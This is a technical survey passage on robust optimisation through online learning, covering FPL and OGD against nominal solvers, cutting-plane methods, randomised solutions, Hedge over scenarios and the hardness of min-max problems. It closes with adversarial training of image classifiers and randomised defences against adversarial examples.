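The problem is to decide whether some x in X satisfies u·x ≥ 1 for every u in U. None does, because (1, 1)·x and (−1, −1)·x have opposite signs or are both zero. The best worst-case value of u·x is 0, at x = (0, 0). In the min-max form, the loss is the shortfall 1 − u·x.

FPL maximises a linear function over a triangle, so it always plays a corner. The solver returns the x with the highest u·x:

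| FPL's move u | Solver's response x | u·x |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | 3 |

The solver succeeds in every round, so the algorithm never reports infeasibility. It returns a weighted average of (0, 1) and (−2, −1). If FPL plays (−1, −1) in a share s of the rounds, this average is (−2s, 1 − 2s). Its value is 4s − 1 against (−1, −1) and 1 − 6s against (2, 1). The lower of these values is at most −1/5, which it reaches at s = 1/5. The average is therefore worse than (0, 0), however long the algorithm runs.

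FPL drives s towards 1/5. When s is below 1/5, (−1, −1) has been the more harmful corner so far, so FPL tends to play it, which raises s. When s is above 1/5, FPL tends to play (2, 1), which lowers s. The average decision therefore approaches (−0.4, 0.6).

The problem is the noise learner's high regret. The average of uₜ·xₜ is 1 + 2s, but the best fixed u would have reduced it to the lower of 4s − 1 and 1 − 6s. The difference is at least 1.6 for every s, so FPL's regret over 10,000 rounds is at least 16,000, whereas its bound against an adaptive adversary would be 1,732.

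The case s = 1/5 also shows how the proof fails. FPL's mean move is (1.4, 0.6), and the mean decision is (−0.4, 0.6). If the two players' draws were independent, the expected value of uₜ·xₜ would be the dot product of these means, −0.2. The actual expected value is 1.4 because the solver reacts to FPL's draw.

OGD handles the same example correctly. Suppose it starts at u = (1, 1) with a step size of 0.5. The solver returns (0, 1), which has a value of exactly 1. The gradient of the shortfall in u is −x = (0, −1), so u moves to (1, 0.5), which is still in U. For this u, no x in X has u·x above 0.5, so an exact solver finds no solution and the algorithm reports infeasibility after two calls.

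FPL cannot do this, because infeasibility shows up only at points between the corners. The algorithm could detect that its output x̄ violates a constraint by running its existing procedure for finding the worst u once more per constraint. But that check would not determine whether some other decision is robust.

### A strong learner against a solver

Pokutta and Xu's Theorem 4.6 gives a condition under which this kind of play does work. Suppose that the noise learner is strong, with regret of at most R_u against anticipatory adversaries with probability at least 1 − δ. In each round, the solver returns the x that minimises f(x, uₜ). If X is convex and f is convex in x, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

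max over u of f(x̄, u) − min over x of max over u of f(x, u) ≤ R_u/T

The proof differs from the one for two learners only in how it deals with the decision player. Since xₜ is the best response to uₜ, f(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ f(x, uₜ) for every x. Summing over the rounds gives

Σₜ f(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ min over x of Σₜ f(x, uₜ)

so the solver's regret is at most zero, and R_x drops out of the earlier bound. The noise learner's regret is still at most R_u, even though xₜ depends on uₜ, because the learner is strong.

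The theorem covers optimisation as well as feasibility. In the triangle example, if the solver always returns its best x and the OGD run continues, the noise moves through (1, 1), (1, 0.5), (0.85, 0.23) and (0.62, 0.08), and the solver returns (0, 1) each time. In the fifth round, u is (0.38, −0.08) and the best x is (0, 0). The gradient is then zero, so both players stay where they are. After 10,000 rounds, x̄ is (0, 0.0004), with a worst-case value of −0.0004.

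If the nominal problem is itself hard, the solver may return only an approximate answer. Suppose that losses are non-negative and that the solver guarantees a loss of at most C times the minimum, for some C > 1. The inequality for the solver then becomes

Σₜ f(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ C × min over x of Σₜ f(x, uₜ)

and the rest of the proof gives

max over u of f(x̄, u) ≤ C × (min over x of max over u of f(x, u)) + R_u/T

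If the best robust plan costs 100 in the worst case and the solver is always within 10% of the minimum, the average plan's worst-case cost is at most 110 plus the learner's average regret. The solver's errors do not accumulate over the rounds. Similarly, a solver that is always within an additive ε of the minimum adds at most ε to the final error.

### When no noise learner is strong enough

Theorem 4.6 does not guarantee that a strong noise learner exists. Suppose again that x and u are both between −1 and 1 and the loss is (x − u)², but x must now keep the loss at or below 1/4 for every u. No x does this, since every x has a worst-case loss of at least 1. But for any single u, the solver can return x = u and get a loss of zero. It therefore succeeds in every round against any noise learner, deterministic or randomised, and the algorithm never reports infeasibility.

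Ben-Tal and colleagues designed Algorithm 2 for quadratic constraints like this one. The loss, x² − 2ux + u², is linear in the pair (u², u), and these pairs form a non-convex set. A better noise learner cannot fix the algorithm here, because the solver can solve every problem it receives.

The proof of Theorem 4.6 shows when this happens. Against a best-responding solver, the noise learner gets at most max_u min_x f(x, u) in each round, while its best fixed move in hindsight gets at least min_x max_u f(x, u). If the second value is larger, the noise learner's regret grows by at least the difference in every round, so the learner cannot be strong. In the example, the difference is 1.

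In the triangle example, U is convex and the loss is linear in each player's choice, so the two numbers are equal and OGD is strong. FPL plays only the corners of U, which makes the numbers differ. The noise player can guarantee a shortfall of 1 if it may choose any point in U, but only 0 if it has to commit to a corner.

### Four ways to repair the algorithm

One can change the noise learner, the order of moves or the solver's input. The table lists the main requirements; R_x and R_u are the two players' regret bounds.

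| Repair | Decision player | Main requirements | Error of x̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic noise learner | Solver that responds to uₜ | Convex U, f concave in u, projections onto U | R_u/T |
| Simultaneous play | Learner that does not see uₜ | A low-regret learner for x | (R_x + R_u)/T |
| Distribution instead of a draw | Solver that responds to the average of f over the distribution | A solver for averaged constraints | R_u/T, plus any sampling error |
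| Reversed roles | OGD, followed by the worst u for xₜ | A pessimisation oracle, gradients in x | R_x/T |

**A deterministic noise learner** changes the original algorithm least. The nominal solver stays the same, and the guarantee holds with certainty. This is the best choice for robust linear programmes, but it does not help with (x − u)².

**Simultaneous play** is the two-learner method from the previous section. The noise can be chosen by FPL even if U is not convex, but the decisions can't come from an arbitrary nominal solver, and the error includes a second regret bound. If both sides use FPL in the triangle example, the expected worst-case value of the average decision is at least −0.033 after a million rounds, while FPL against a solver never does better than −0.2.

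**Giving the solver the distribution** means that it minimises the average of f(x, u) over all the moves FPL might make. The distribution depends only on the past, so the solver cannot exploit the current draw. As with playing the mean in the convex case, the noise learner's loss is its expected loss, for which the regret bound always holds. Chen and co-authors do this with Hedge. In the triangle example, the solver would receive the mean move. When the mean is (1.4, 0.6), no decision has a value above 0.6, so the solver reports infeasibility.

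This repair also works for (x − u)². If the distribution gives −1 and 1 equal probability, the average loss is x² + 1, which is never below 1, so the solver immediately reports that the average loss cannot be 1/4. The solver must be able to handle averages like this one, which no single u produces.

Reversing the roles also works without convexity in u. Pokutta and Xu prove a counterpart of Theorem 4.6 in which the decision player is the strong learner and the noise player responds with the worst u. The noise player's regret is then at most zero, whatever the shape of U. With OGD for x and the loss (x − u)², the average decision has a worst-case loss of at most 1.08 after 10,000 rounds. This version uses the pessimisation oracle instead of the nominal solver.

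### Which results survive

All the results for Algorithm 1 still hold. The FPL versions for linear and semidefinite programmes no longer have valid proofs, but this matters little because the OGD versions cover the same problems with better bounds. For a linear programme with K uncertain parameters per constraint, the FPL bound was larger by a factor of K. With K = 100, σ = 0.5, ε = 0.01, 100 constraints and a 1% chance of failure, the formula in Algorithm 2 gives about 74 million solver calls, compared with 10,000 for OGD.

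The results for non-convex uncertainty, including the general guarantee in Theorem 4 and the bound for robust quadratic programmes, have no such replacement. The example with (x − u)² shows that the general guarantee is false, not merely unproven. Robust quadratic programmes with a single ellipsoid can still be solved as semidefinite programmes, but there is no longer a guarantee for solving them by passing one draw at a time to an ordinary quadratic solver.

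Giving the solver the distribution recovers much of this. For each u, the constraint is a convex quadratic in x, so its average over u is too, and the ordinary quadratic solver can still handle it. However, the algorithm has to estimate the mean of (uuᵀ, u) under FPL's distribution from samples. With σ = ρ = 1, about 2,000 draws per round keep the expected sampling error below 0.1. Each draw requires solving a trust-region problem, but the number of calls to the quadratic solver does not increase.

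*Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* avoids random draws by replacing the trust-region problem with an equivalent one that is concave in the noise. On the unit ball, one can do this by adding λ(1 − ‖u‖²) to the constraint function, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q. The new function is concave in u and has the same maximum, because the original function reaches its maximum on the surface of the ball, where the added term is zero. Since λ depends on x, the constraint is no longer an ordinary quadratic, but gradient steps still work for both players. Finding an eigenvector takes the most computation in each round, and the number of rounds grows at a similar rate to that in the original claim.

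Ben-Tal and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or a reply. Pokutta and Xu's paper first appeared in February 2017, but that November *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* still presented both original theorems as special cases of its own result. That result requires the noise learner's regret bound to hold for every sequence of decisions, and FPL's bound does not if the solver sees FPL's draw. The November paper also recommends FPL for non-convex sets, which is sound in its own method, where both players move at once, but not with a solver that responds to the draw.

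### Cutting planes and later methods

A cutting-plane method by Almir Mutapcic and Stephen Boyd, published in 2009, also alternates between a solver and a pessimisation oracle, but it remembers all the noise it has found:

1. Solve the problem for a finite list of parameter values.
2. Find the worst parameters for the resulting decision.
3. If the decision fails for them, add them to the list and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

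This method uses neither regret nor random draws, so Pokutta and Xu's objection does not apply. In the triangle example, the method starts with (1, 1) and gets the decision (0, 1), for which the worst parameters are (−1, −1). No decision satisfies both constraints, so the method reports infeasibility at the second call. The question about (x − u)² also takes two calls if the list starts with u = 1 and the solver returns x = 1, because the worst response is then u = −1 and no x is within 1/2 of both 1 and −1.

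For cutting planes, the worst-case bound on the number of iterations is of order (1/ε)ⁿ with n decision variables, or about 10¹⁰ for n = 10 and ε = 0.1, whereas the bounds from online learning grow as 1/ε². The problem also gets larger in every iteration and may lose special structure, such as that of a network flow. Even so, Ben-Tal and colleagues describe the method's practical performance as impressive.

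*Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* compares these approaches in theory and in a preliminary experiment. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 variables, 100 constraints and 100 uncertain parameters per constraint, a round of gradient steps takes on the order of 110,000 arithmetic operations. A call to an interior-point solver, a standard type of solver for convex problems, takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ at ε = 0.01, also ignoring constants. On robust quadratic programmes for choosing portfolios, the methods that call a nominal solver were faster for small problems, and gradient steps were faster for large ones. Solvers can also detect infeasibility early, whereas the gradient method can do so only once its regret bounds are small enough.

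Later work also looks for methods that need only a nominal solver or only gradients. *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation* (2021) uses gradients. Besançon and Kurtz (2024), in *A Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Oracle-based Robust Optimization*, keep the solver and consider problems where only the objective is uncertain. The worst-case objective is then a maximum of linear functions, which has kinks, so they smooth it and apply the Frank–Wolfe method. Each step of this method uses the nominal solver to minimise a linear approximation of the objective over the feasible set. The gradient of a smoothed maximum is typically a weighted average of the possible parameter vectors, so the solver responds to an average instead of a random draw, as in the repair that gives it the distribution. Besançon and Kurtz claim the best known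 bound on the number of solver calls for this setting, and better results than earlier methods on high-dimensional problems.

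## Non-convex problems and randomised solutions

The guarantees for the average decision x̄ require the set X to be convex and the loss f(x, u) to be convex in x. Without convexity, the average of several good decisions may be bad. For example, a ship can pass a rock on either side, but the average of the two courses leads onto the rock. The average may also fall outside X, as with routes through a road network. The algorithm can instead return the list x₁, …, x_T, from which the user draws one decision at random. This gives a randomised solution, which is a probability distribution over decisions. Its value depends on whether the adversary moves before or after seeing the draw.

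### Hidden and visible draws

Suppose a traveller can take one of two routes and an adversary blocks one of them. The loss is 1 if the traveller is caught and 0 otherwise. Either route on its own has a worst-case loss of 1. If the traveller tosses a fair coin and the adversary has to choose without seeing it, the traveller is caught half the time, whichever route the adversary blocks. If the adversary sees the coin first, the traveller is caught every time. The two cases correspond to different quantities:

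- hidden draw: max over u of E f(x, u) = 1/2
- visible draw: E [max over u of f(x, u)] = 1

Here E averages over the traveller's draw. The hidden-draw loss is never higher than the visible-draw loss, because an adversary that sees the draw can ignore it. The visible-draw loss is an average of the worst-case losses of single decisions, so it cannot be lower than the worst-case loss of the best single decision. Randomising therefore cannot reduce the worst-case loss if the adversary sees the draw before it moves.

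*An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, with a loss of 1 for losing and −1 for winning. Any fixed choice has a worst-case loss of 1, while choosing each option with probability 1/3 has a worst-case expected loss of 0. An opponent who sees which option was drawn before playing still wins every time.

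Whether a randomised solution is suitable depends on what a real opponent sees when someone uses it, whereas an anticipatory adversary inside an algorithm sees the draw of a simulated learner. Pokutta and Xu recommend randomised solutions when the environment does not react to the decision, or when the opponent must act before observing it. The user also has to make a fresh draw each time, like a learner facing an adaptive adversary.

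### A guarantee without convexity

Pokutta and Xu's Theorem B.1 uses the same two simultaneous learners as their main algorithm, but changes the output. Instead of averaging the decisions, the algorithm returns the distribution μ̄ that gives each of x₁, …, x_T probability 1/T. If the regret bounds R_x and R_u each hold with probability at least 1 − δ against adaptive adversaries, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

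max over u of E f(x, u) under μ̄ − min over μ of [max over u of E f(x, u) under μ] ≤ (R_x + R_u)/T

The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of X, U or f, and it compares μ̄ with the best distribution, which may be much better than any single decision.

The proof differs from the one for x̄ in two places. The earlier proof needed convexity to show that the loss at the average decision is at most the average loss. This proof does not need that step, because the expected loss under μ̄ equals the average loss over the rounds. It must also compare the decision learner with distributions, whereas regret compares it only with single decisions. The regret bound still applies, because against any fixed list of noise moves some single decision does at least as well as the best distribution.

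If both players in the traveller's problem use sampled Hedge, each has an expected regret of at most 167 over 10,000 rounds. The worst-case probability of being caught under μ̄ is then at most 0.534 in expectation, compared with the best possible value of 0.5.

Pokutta and Xu also prove a version in which the decision player is a strong learner and the noise player responds to xₜ with the worst u. But no strong learner exists if randomising lowers the worst-case loss. Let V be the worst-case loss of the best single decision and V* that of the best distribution over decisions. The decision learner's regret is at least T(V − V*), by much the same argument as for a noise learner against a best-responding solver. For the traveller, this bound is T/2. When V* is below V, either both players must move at once or the noise player must respond to the learner's distribution rather than to the decision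 drawn from it.

### Hedge over a list of scenarios

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, study problems with a finite list of m scenarios, each with its own loss function Lᵢ between 0 and 1. Their algorithm runs Hedge on the scenarios and uses a solver for the decisions:

1. Give every scenario the same weight.
2. In round t, pass the weights to the solver. It returns a decision xₜ whose weighted average loss is at most α times the minimum.
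3. Multiply the weight of each scenario by exp(η × Lᵢ(xₜ)), so that the scenarios where xₜ did badly gain weight.
4. After T rounds, return the uniform distribution over x₁, …, x_T.

The solver responds to all the weights and not to one scenario drawn from them, so the flaw in the FPL-based algorithm does not arise. With a suitable η, the worst-case expected loss is at most

αV + √(2 ln m / T)

where V is again the worst-case loss of the best single decision. With 1,000 scenarios and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 0.037. The proof combines two facts. Hedge's average payoff is within that term of the payoff of the worst scenario in hindsight, and the solver keeps the payoff in each round to at most αV. In fact, the solver keeps it to at most αV*, since no set of weights can make the best distribution lose more than V*. The bound therefore also holds with V* in place of V. For the traveller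 this matters, because V is 1 and a bound of 1 or more says nothing.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound of α(1 + η)V + (ln m)/(ηT), which is better when V is small. Suppose there are 1,000 scenarios, the solver is exact and V is 0.01. Guaranteeing a loss of 0.02 takes about 138,000 rounds under the earlier bound, but about 2,800 under this one with η = 0.5. If the scenarios form a convex set of parameters and the loss is concave in them, OGD can replace Hedge and there can be infinitely many scenarios.

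Prediction problems often allow a single deterministic solution even though training is non-convex. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, but common loss functions are convex in its prediction. Averaging the predictions of all T networks therefore gives a loss no higher than the expected loss of a network drawn at random, in every scenario. The averaged prediction involves no random choice that an opponent could observe. However, the user has to run all T networks on each input. Chen and colleagues describe the combined networks as one larger network with an extra layer.

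They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with four sets of four distortions. In every round, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on the current mixture of distortions. The table gives the loss on the worst distortion in each set after 50 rounds, averaged over ten runs.

| Set of distortions | One network drawn at random | Average of the 50 networks' predictions |
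|---|---|---|
| Background | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Shrinking | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| Pixels | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 1.25 | 0.33 |

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct digit. Guessing uniformly among the ten digits would give a loss of 2.30. A loss of 1.25 corresponds to a typical p of 29%, and a loss of 0.19 to 83%. The method also clearly beat training on each distortion separately, alternating between them, and training on a fixed equal mixture. The comparison with the fixed mixture is the most informative, because training on that mixture differs from one version of the method only in leaving out Hedge's updates.

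Convexity guarantees that the right-hand column is no higher than the left, but not that the difference is so large. Each network trained on 500 batches of 100 images, less than one pass through the 55,000 training images, so part of the difference may come from combining many undertrained networks. The theorem does not strictly cover the experiment, since this loss can exceed 1 and nobody knows α for neural network training. The adversary is also mild, because it picks one distortion for the whole data set, while a real attacker could pick the worst alteration for each image.

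Their other experiment concerns the spread of influence through a network. The task is to choose k people so that a message starting with them reaches as many others as possible, when any of m networks might be the real one. Even with one known network, finding the best set is NP-hard. A greedy solver, which keeps adding the person who increases the reach most, is guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum. The guarantee also holds for a weighted mixture of networks, so the algorithm can use this solver. On ten random subnetworks of a graph of Wikipedia votes with 7,115 nodes, the randomised solution had a higher worst-case reach than all three baselines whenever the algorithm ran for more than 50 rounds.

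One could avoid the random draw by using the union of all the sets, since adding people never reduces the reach. But under the guarantee this union can have up to k ln m/(Vε²) members, where V is now the best worst-case reach as a fraction of the maximum and ε is the accuracy. For k = 10, m = 10, V = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 4,600 people.

### When a single decision is hard to find

Chen and colleagues prove that finding a good single decision can be NP-hard even with a perfect solver for weighted mixtures. One example of their construction has 100 scenarios, and the decision is to choose ten items. Each scenario has ten special items, which together incur a loss of 1 in that scenario and none in any other.

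The solver's task is easy because it only has to find the least likely scenario and pick its special items, which gives an expected loss of at most 0.01. The randomised problem is also easy, since drawing one of the 100 scenarios at random and picking its special items gives an expected loss of 0.01 in every scenario. But each of these decisions has a loss of 1 in one scenario, so an adversary that sees the draw can always cause a loss of 1.

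A good single decision has to use other items. Each of these stands for a set of scenarios, and adds 0.02 to the loss in the scenarios in its set and 0.001 in the rest. If ten sets exist, no two of which share a scenario, picking them keeps the loss below 0.03 in every scenario. Otherwise, every decision has a loss of at least 0.04 in some scenario. Telling these cases apart means solving the set packing problem, which is NP-hard when the number of sets to be chosen is part of the input.

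### What solvers can and cannot do

Running Hedge over scenarios is practical when the list of scenarios is short, however many decisions there are. If both lists are very long, the learner needs to work through a solver instead of keeping a weight for every action. FPL does this for linear losses. *Online Non-Convex Learning* shows that FPL also achieves the best possible rate for non-convex losses, an average regret of order 1/√T, provided the losses do not change too steeply. The best earlier bound for FPL was of order T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the new rate and a million at the old one.

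In each round, the solver minimises the sum of the past losses minus σ·x, where σ is a fresh random vector. The proof shows that consecutive decisions are usually close. In one dimension, the decision never falls as σ rises, and raising σ by slightly more than the maximum slope of a loss outweighs the effect of one extra loss. The next decision therefore lies between the decisions that the current losses would give if σ were lowered or raised by that amount. Since the interval of decisions is bounded, the decision cannot rise quickly over a wide range of σ, so a small change in σ usually has little effect. More noise makes the decisions more stable but less accurate, and the best balance gives the 1/√T rate.

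Two such learners can approximate the best randomised solution of a game that is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other. But the solver has to find a nearly global minimum each time, and the regret bound grows as d^(3/2) in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 in 100 dimensions only after 100 million rounds, so it is of little use for neural networks with millions of weights.

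A solver can be enough without added noise if the opponent changes slowly. Grnarova and colleagues apply this idea to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Their generator follows the leader, choosing the best network against all past discriminators. The discriminator has a single layer, which makes the game concave for it, and it learns by a gradient method. In a run of 10,000 rounds, this method moves it by at most 0.7% of its set's diameter per round. The generator's loss function therefore changes little between rounds, which keeps its total regret over T rounds to order √T. The method produces a mixture of generators whose error shrinks as 1/√T. The generator may be any network, but the proof assumes that the program can find the best one in every round.

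Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, study how much a solver helps when the losses have no special structure. Their learner chooses among N actions, and its solver finds the best action for any mixture of the adversary's moves in a single step. They prove that the total computing time needed for low average regret is of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, compared with order N without a solver. For a million actions, this reduces the number of steps from roughly a million to roughly 1,000. For 2⁶⁰ actions, as with 60 yes-or-no choices, the learner still needs about a billion steps.

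Hazan and Koren's algorithm ranks actions by the last round in which they led, meaning they had the lowest total loss so far. For a game of T rounds, it draws about 2√N ln T actions at random, which almost certainly include one of the √N top-ranked actions. Until that action leads for the last time, the algorithm competes with it by running exponential weights on the random sample. From then on, at most √N different actions can lead, so the algorithm only has to track those. To make the guarantee hold against adaptive adversaries, the algorithm uses one random draw to play and separate draws to update itself, so that its past actions reveal nothing about its next one.

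The lower bound comes from a search problem on the 2ᵈ corners of a d-dimensional cube. Each corner has a height, and the single peak can be reached by climbing from any corner. Any algorithm that looks up heights one at a time needs about 2^(d/2) queries to find out whether the peak's height is even or odd. Hazan and Koren turn this problem into a game whose value depends on the answer. The best response to any mixture of corners is the peak if the mixture contains it, and otherwise the highest corner next to those in the mixture. Each call to the solver therefore helps no more than a few steps of climbing would.

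Under one lower bound, non-convex learning in d dimensions can take time exponential in d, even if the losses change slowly and the solver is perfect. This is consistent with the result that follow-the-perturbed-leader (FPL) needs a number of rounds only polynomial in d, because the two results assume different solvers. FPL's solver must handle losses with a random linear function added, whereas the solver in the lower bound accepts only mixtures of losses the adversary could have chosen. Whether FPL is practical therefore depends on whether the available solver can handle the added term.

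### Hardness of non-convex min-max problems

Without a global solver, one might settle for a local solution, a pair (x, u) at which neither player can gain much by a small move. When minimising a smooth function, gradient descent finds a point with a near-zero gradient in a number of steps that does not depend on the dimension. Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2020 that min-max problems are much harder. Approximate local solutions of a suitable accuracy always exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete, and therefore as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. They also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that a method using only function values and gradients can need exponentially many evaluations.

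Their constraints link the players' choices, so x limits which u are allowed. In adversarial training, the network's weights do not limit the attacker's alterations, so the theorem does not settle how hard that problem is. It does rule out a general method for non-convex min-max problems that is as dependable as gradient descent is for minimisation. Theorem B.1 does not avoid this difficulty, because it assumes both players already have low-regret learners.

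### Randomised classifiers

A randomised classifier draws one of several classifiers each time it receives an input. An attacker who knows the classifiers and their probabilities, but not the draw, has to pick an alteration that works against the mixture. Suppose there are two classifiers, each used half the time, and 100 inputs:

- On 30 inputs, the attacker can fool only the first classifier.
- On 40 inputs, he can fool only the second.
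- On 20 inputs, he can fool either one, but no single alteration fools both.
- On the other 10 inputs, he can fool neither.

Under attack, the first classifier alone has an error rate of 50%, and the second has 60%. If the attacker sees the draw, the mixture has an error rate of 55%, the average of the two. If he doesn't see it, the rate is 45%, because he succeeds only half the time on the 20 inputs that need different alterations.

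Rafael Pinot and co-authors argued for such mixtures in 2020. They studied a game between classifier and attacker that penalises the attacker for altering inputs, and showed that it has no equilibrium when both are deterministic. They also showed that, under mild conditions on the data, any deterministic classifier can be beaten by some randomised one. In experiments, their mixtures did considerably better than standard adversarial training. Laurent Meunier and co-authors showed in 2021 that if both sides may randomise, it makes no difference which commits to a distribution first. They also gave algorithms for finding a nearly optimal mixture of classifiers.

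Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag re-examined the experimental gains in 2022. They showed that the usual evaluation could miss harmful alterations, which made a mixture look safer than it was. Under an evaluation designed for mixtures, the ones they tested were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. The earlier evaluations had underestimated the hidden-draw loss because they failed to find the maximum over u, so the difference did not come from letting the attacker see the draw. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when mixtures can help and proposed a training method for them, which they reported to be effective under stronger evaluation.

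Also in 2023, Lucas Gnecco Heredia and co-authors explained much of the disagreement. A mixture beats every classifier in it exactly when the gain from hiding which classifier is drawn exceeds the difference between the classifiers' average error and their lowest error. In the example, the gain is 10 percentage points and the difference is 5. If a single alteration could fool both classifiers on each of the 20 inputs, there would be no gain, and using the first classifier alone would be better.

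They also proved that with two labels, for any randomised classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well. Suppose the labels in the example are "spam" and "harmless". One rule could mark a message as spam if either classifier does, and another only if both do. On each of the 90 inputs where the attacker can fool at least one classifier, exactly one of these rules fails. The "either" rule fails on the harmless messages and the "both" rule on the spam, so one of them fails on at most 45 inputs. In general, each rule marks a message as spam if the mixture would do so with probability above some cut-off. Averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, the error of these rules under attack equals that of the mixture, so at least one rule is no worse than the mixture.

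This result is consistent with the theorem of Pinot and co-authors, because the averaging argument fails if the attacker is penalised for altering inputs. A mixture can still be useful, because it runs only one classifier on each input, whereas the deterministic rule may have to run all of them.

Gnecco Heredia and co-authors showed in work published in 2025 that randomising can beat every deterministic classifier when there are three or more labels. Suppose three equally common inputs have different labels, and the attacker can make any two of them look identical, but not all three. For each pair, a deterministic classifier must give the shared altered version one label, so the attacker can cause an error on the other input. At most one of the three inputs is therefore safe, and the error rate under attack is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a fair coin between the two possible labels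 for each shared version has an error rate of 1/2.

That figure applies when the attacker has one attempt per input. Keane Lucas and co-authors pointed out in 2023 that randomness helps attackers who can keep trying, since an alteration that fails once may succeed on the next draw. With two attempts in the three-label example, the attacker succeeds with probability 3/4, so the best deterministic classifier is already safer. In the two-classifier example, a persistent attacker eventually succeeds on 90 of the 100 inputs, compared with 50 for the first classifier alone.

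## Adversarial training of image classifiers

To make a single image classifier robust, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, approach the min-max problem of adversarial training with a loop of four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Add a random alteration to each image, within the attacker's budget.
3. Take several gradient steps that raise the network's loss on each image. After each step, bring the alteration back within the budget.
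4. Update the weights by a gradient step that lowers the loss on the altered images.

Steps 2 and 3 are an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss instead of decreasing it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues allow each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training uses seven steps, each of which moves every value up or down by 2. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the maximum allowed size.

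Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although different weights would have produced different ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the alterations maximise the loss exactly and the loss is continuously differentiable. The gradient at the altered images then gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks, because the loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In their experiments, the loss on altered training images still fell steadily.

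They also tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor maxima. For each of five images per data set, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different alterations of the image, but with similar losses and no outliers. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. Better maxima could still exist where gradient steps rarely lead, and even small differences in loss can matter. On MNIST's handwritten digits, their robust network classified 91.8% of the test images correctly under a 100-step attack with one starting point per image, and 89.3% with 20 starting points.

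### The attacker sees the weights

In the repeated game, the learner's action in round t is the weight vector wₜ, and the attacker responds with alterations δₜ. An attacker that responds to a randomised learner's current action is anticipatory, so the network has to be a strong learner. The training loop is therefore the one-learner method with the roles reversed, since here the decision player learns and the noise player responds with the worst case.

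Gradient descent would meet this requirement if the loss were convex in the weights. The regret bound for online gradient descent (OGD) holds for every starting point, so it covers random starting weights. Random batches do not invalidate it either, because the loop draws each batch after fixing wₜ. If the attack alters each image separately, the batch gradient on average equals the gradient over all the altered images. The best robust weights do not depend on which batches are drawn, so the bound against them holds in expectation.

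The full guarantee requires more than the loop supplies:

| | Requirement | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Convex in the weights | Not convex for deep networks |
| Attack | The worst alteration, or a known approximation to it | A few gradient steps, with an unknown gap |
| Output | The average of all the weight vectors | The last network, or the best one on validation data |

A weaker attack, like an approximate solver, is acceptable if one knows how weak it is. If losses are non-negative and the attack always reaches at least 1/C of the highest possible loss, the bound on the worst-case loss grows by a factor of C. But nobody knows C for PGD on a deep network.

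Averaging weights can ruin a network. For example, a network with a single input z and two hidden neurons can compute max(0, z) − max(0, −z), which equals z. Swapping the two neurons and their weights leaves the output unchanged. But averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

One can avoid averaging by keeping the best network. Let V be the lowest possible worst-case loss. If the attack is exact and the regret is at most R, the average worst-case loss of w₁, …, w_T is at most V + R/T, so at least one of these networks has a worst-case loss within this bound. A practical version is to choose the network with the highest accuracy on attacked validation images. This still leaves the main difficulty of showing that gradient descent has low regret on a non-convex loss.

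### Regret bounds for very wide networks

A neural network with enough neurons per layer can change its output considerably while each weight moves very little. Near the initial weights, the network's output is almost linear in the weights. A loss that is convex in the prediction is then almost convex in the weights, so OGD's regret bound holds approximately.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, use this to analyse the training loop. Let L_A(w) be the training loss when a given attack A alters the images, and L*(w) the loss under the worst permitted alterations. Their proof has three main steps:

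1. In each round, hold the altered images fixed. The loss on them is then a nearly convex function of the weights, chosen by an adversary that has seen wₜ.
2. Apply the regret bound. The average of L_A(wₜ) is at most the average loss of any fixed w on the same altered images, plus a small error.
3. No attack does more harm to w than the worst one, so the average loss of w is at most L*(w).

At least one round therefore has L_A(wₜ) ≤ L*(w) + ε for the best w near the starting point. The argument works even if the attack changes abruptly as the weights change, because the gradient is taken with the images held fixed.

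For deep networks, Gao and colleagues assume that the loop projects the weights back into a small region around the starting point after every step. Ignoring constants, a network with H layers must be at least R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ neurons wide, where R now measures the size of the region. For R = 1, H = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 660 billion neurons per layer. For two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, they need no projection, and the width only has to be of order R⁴/ε².

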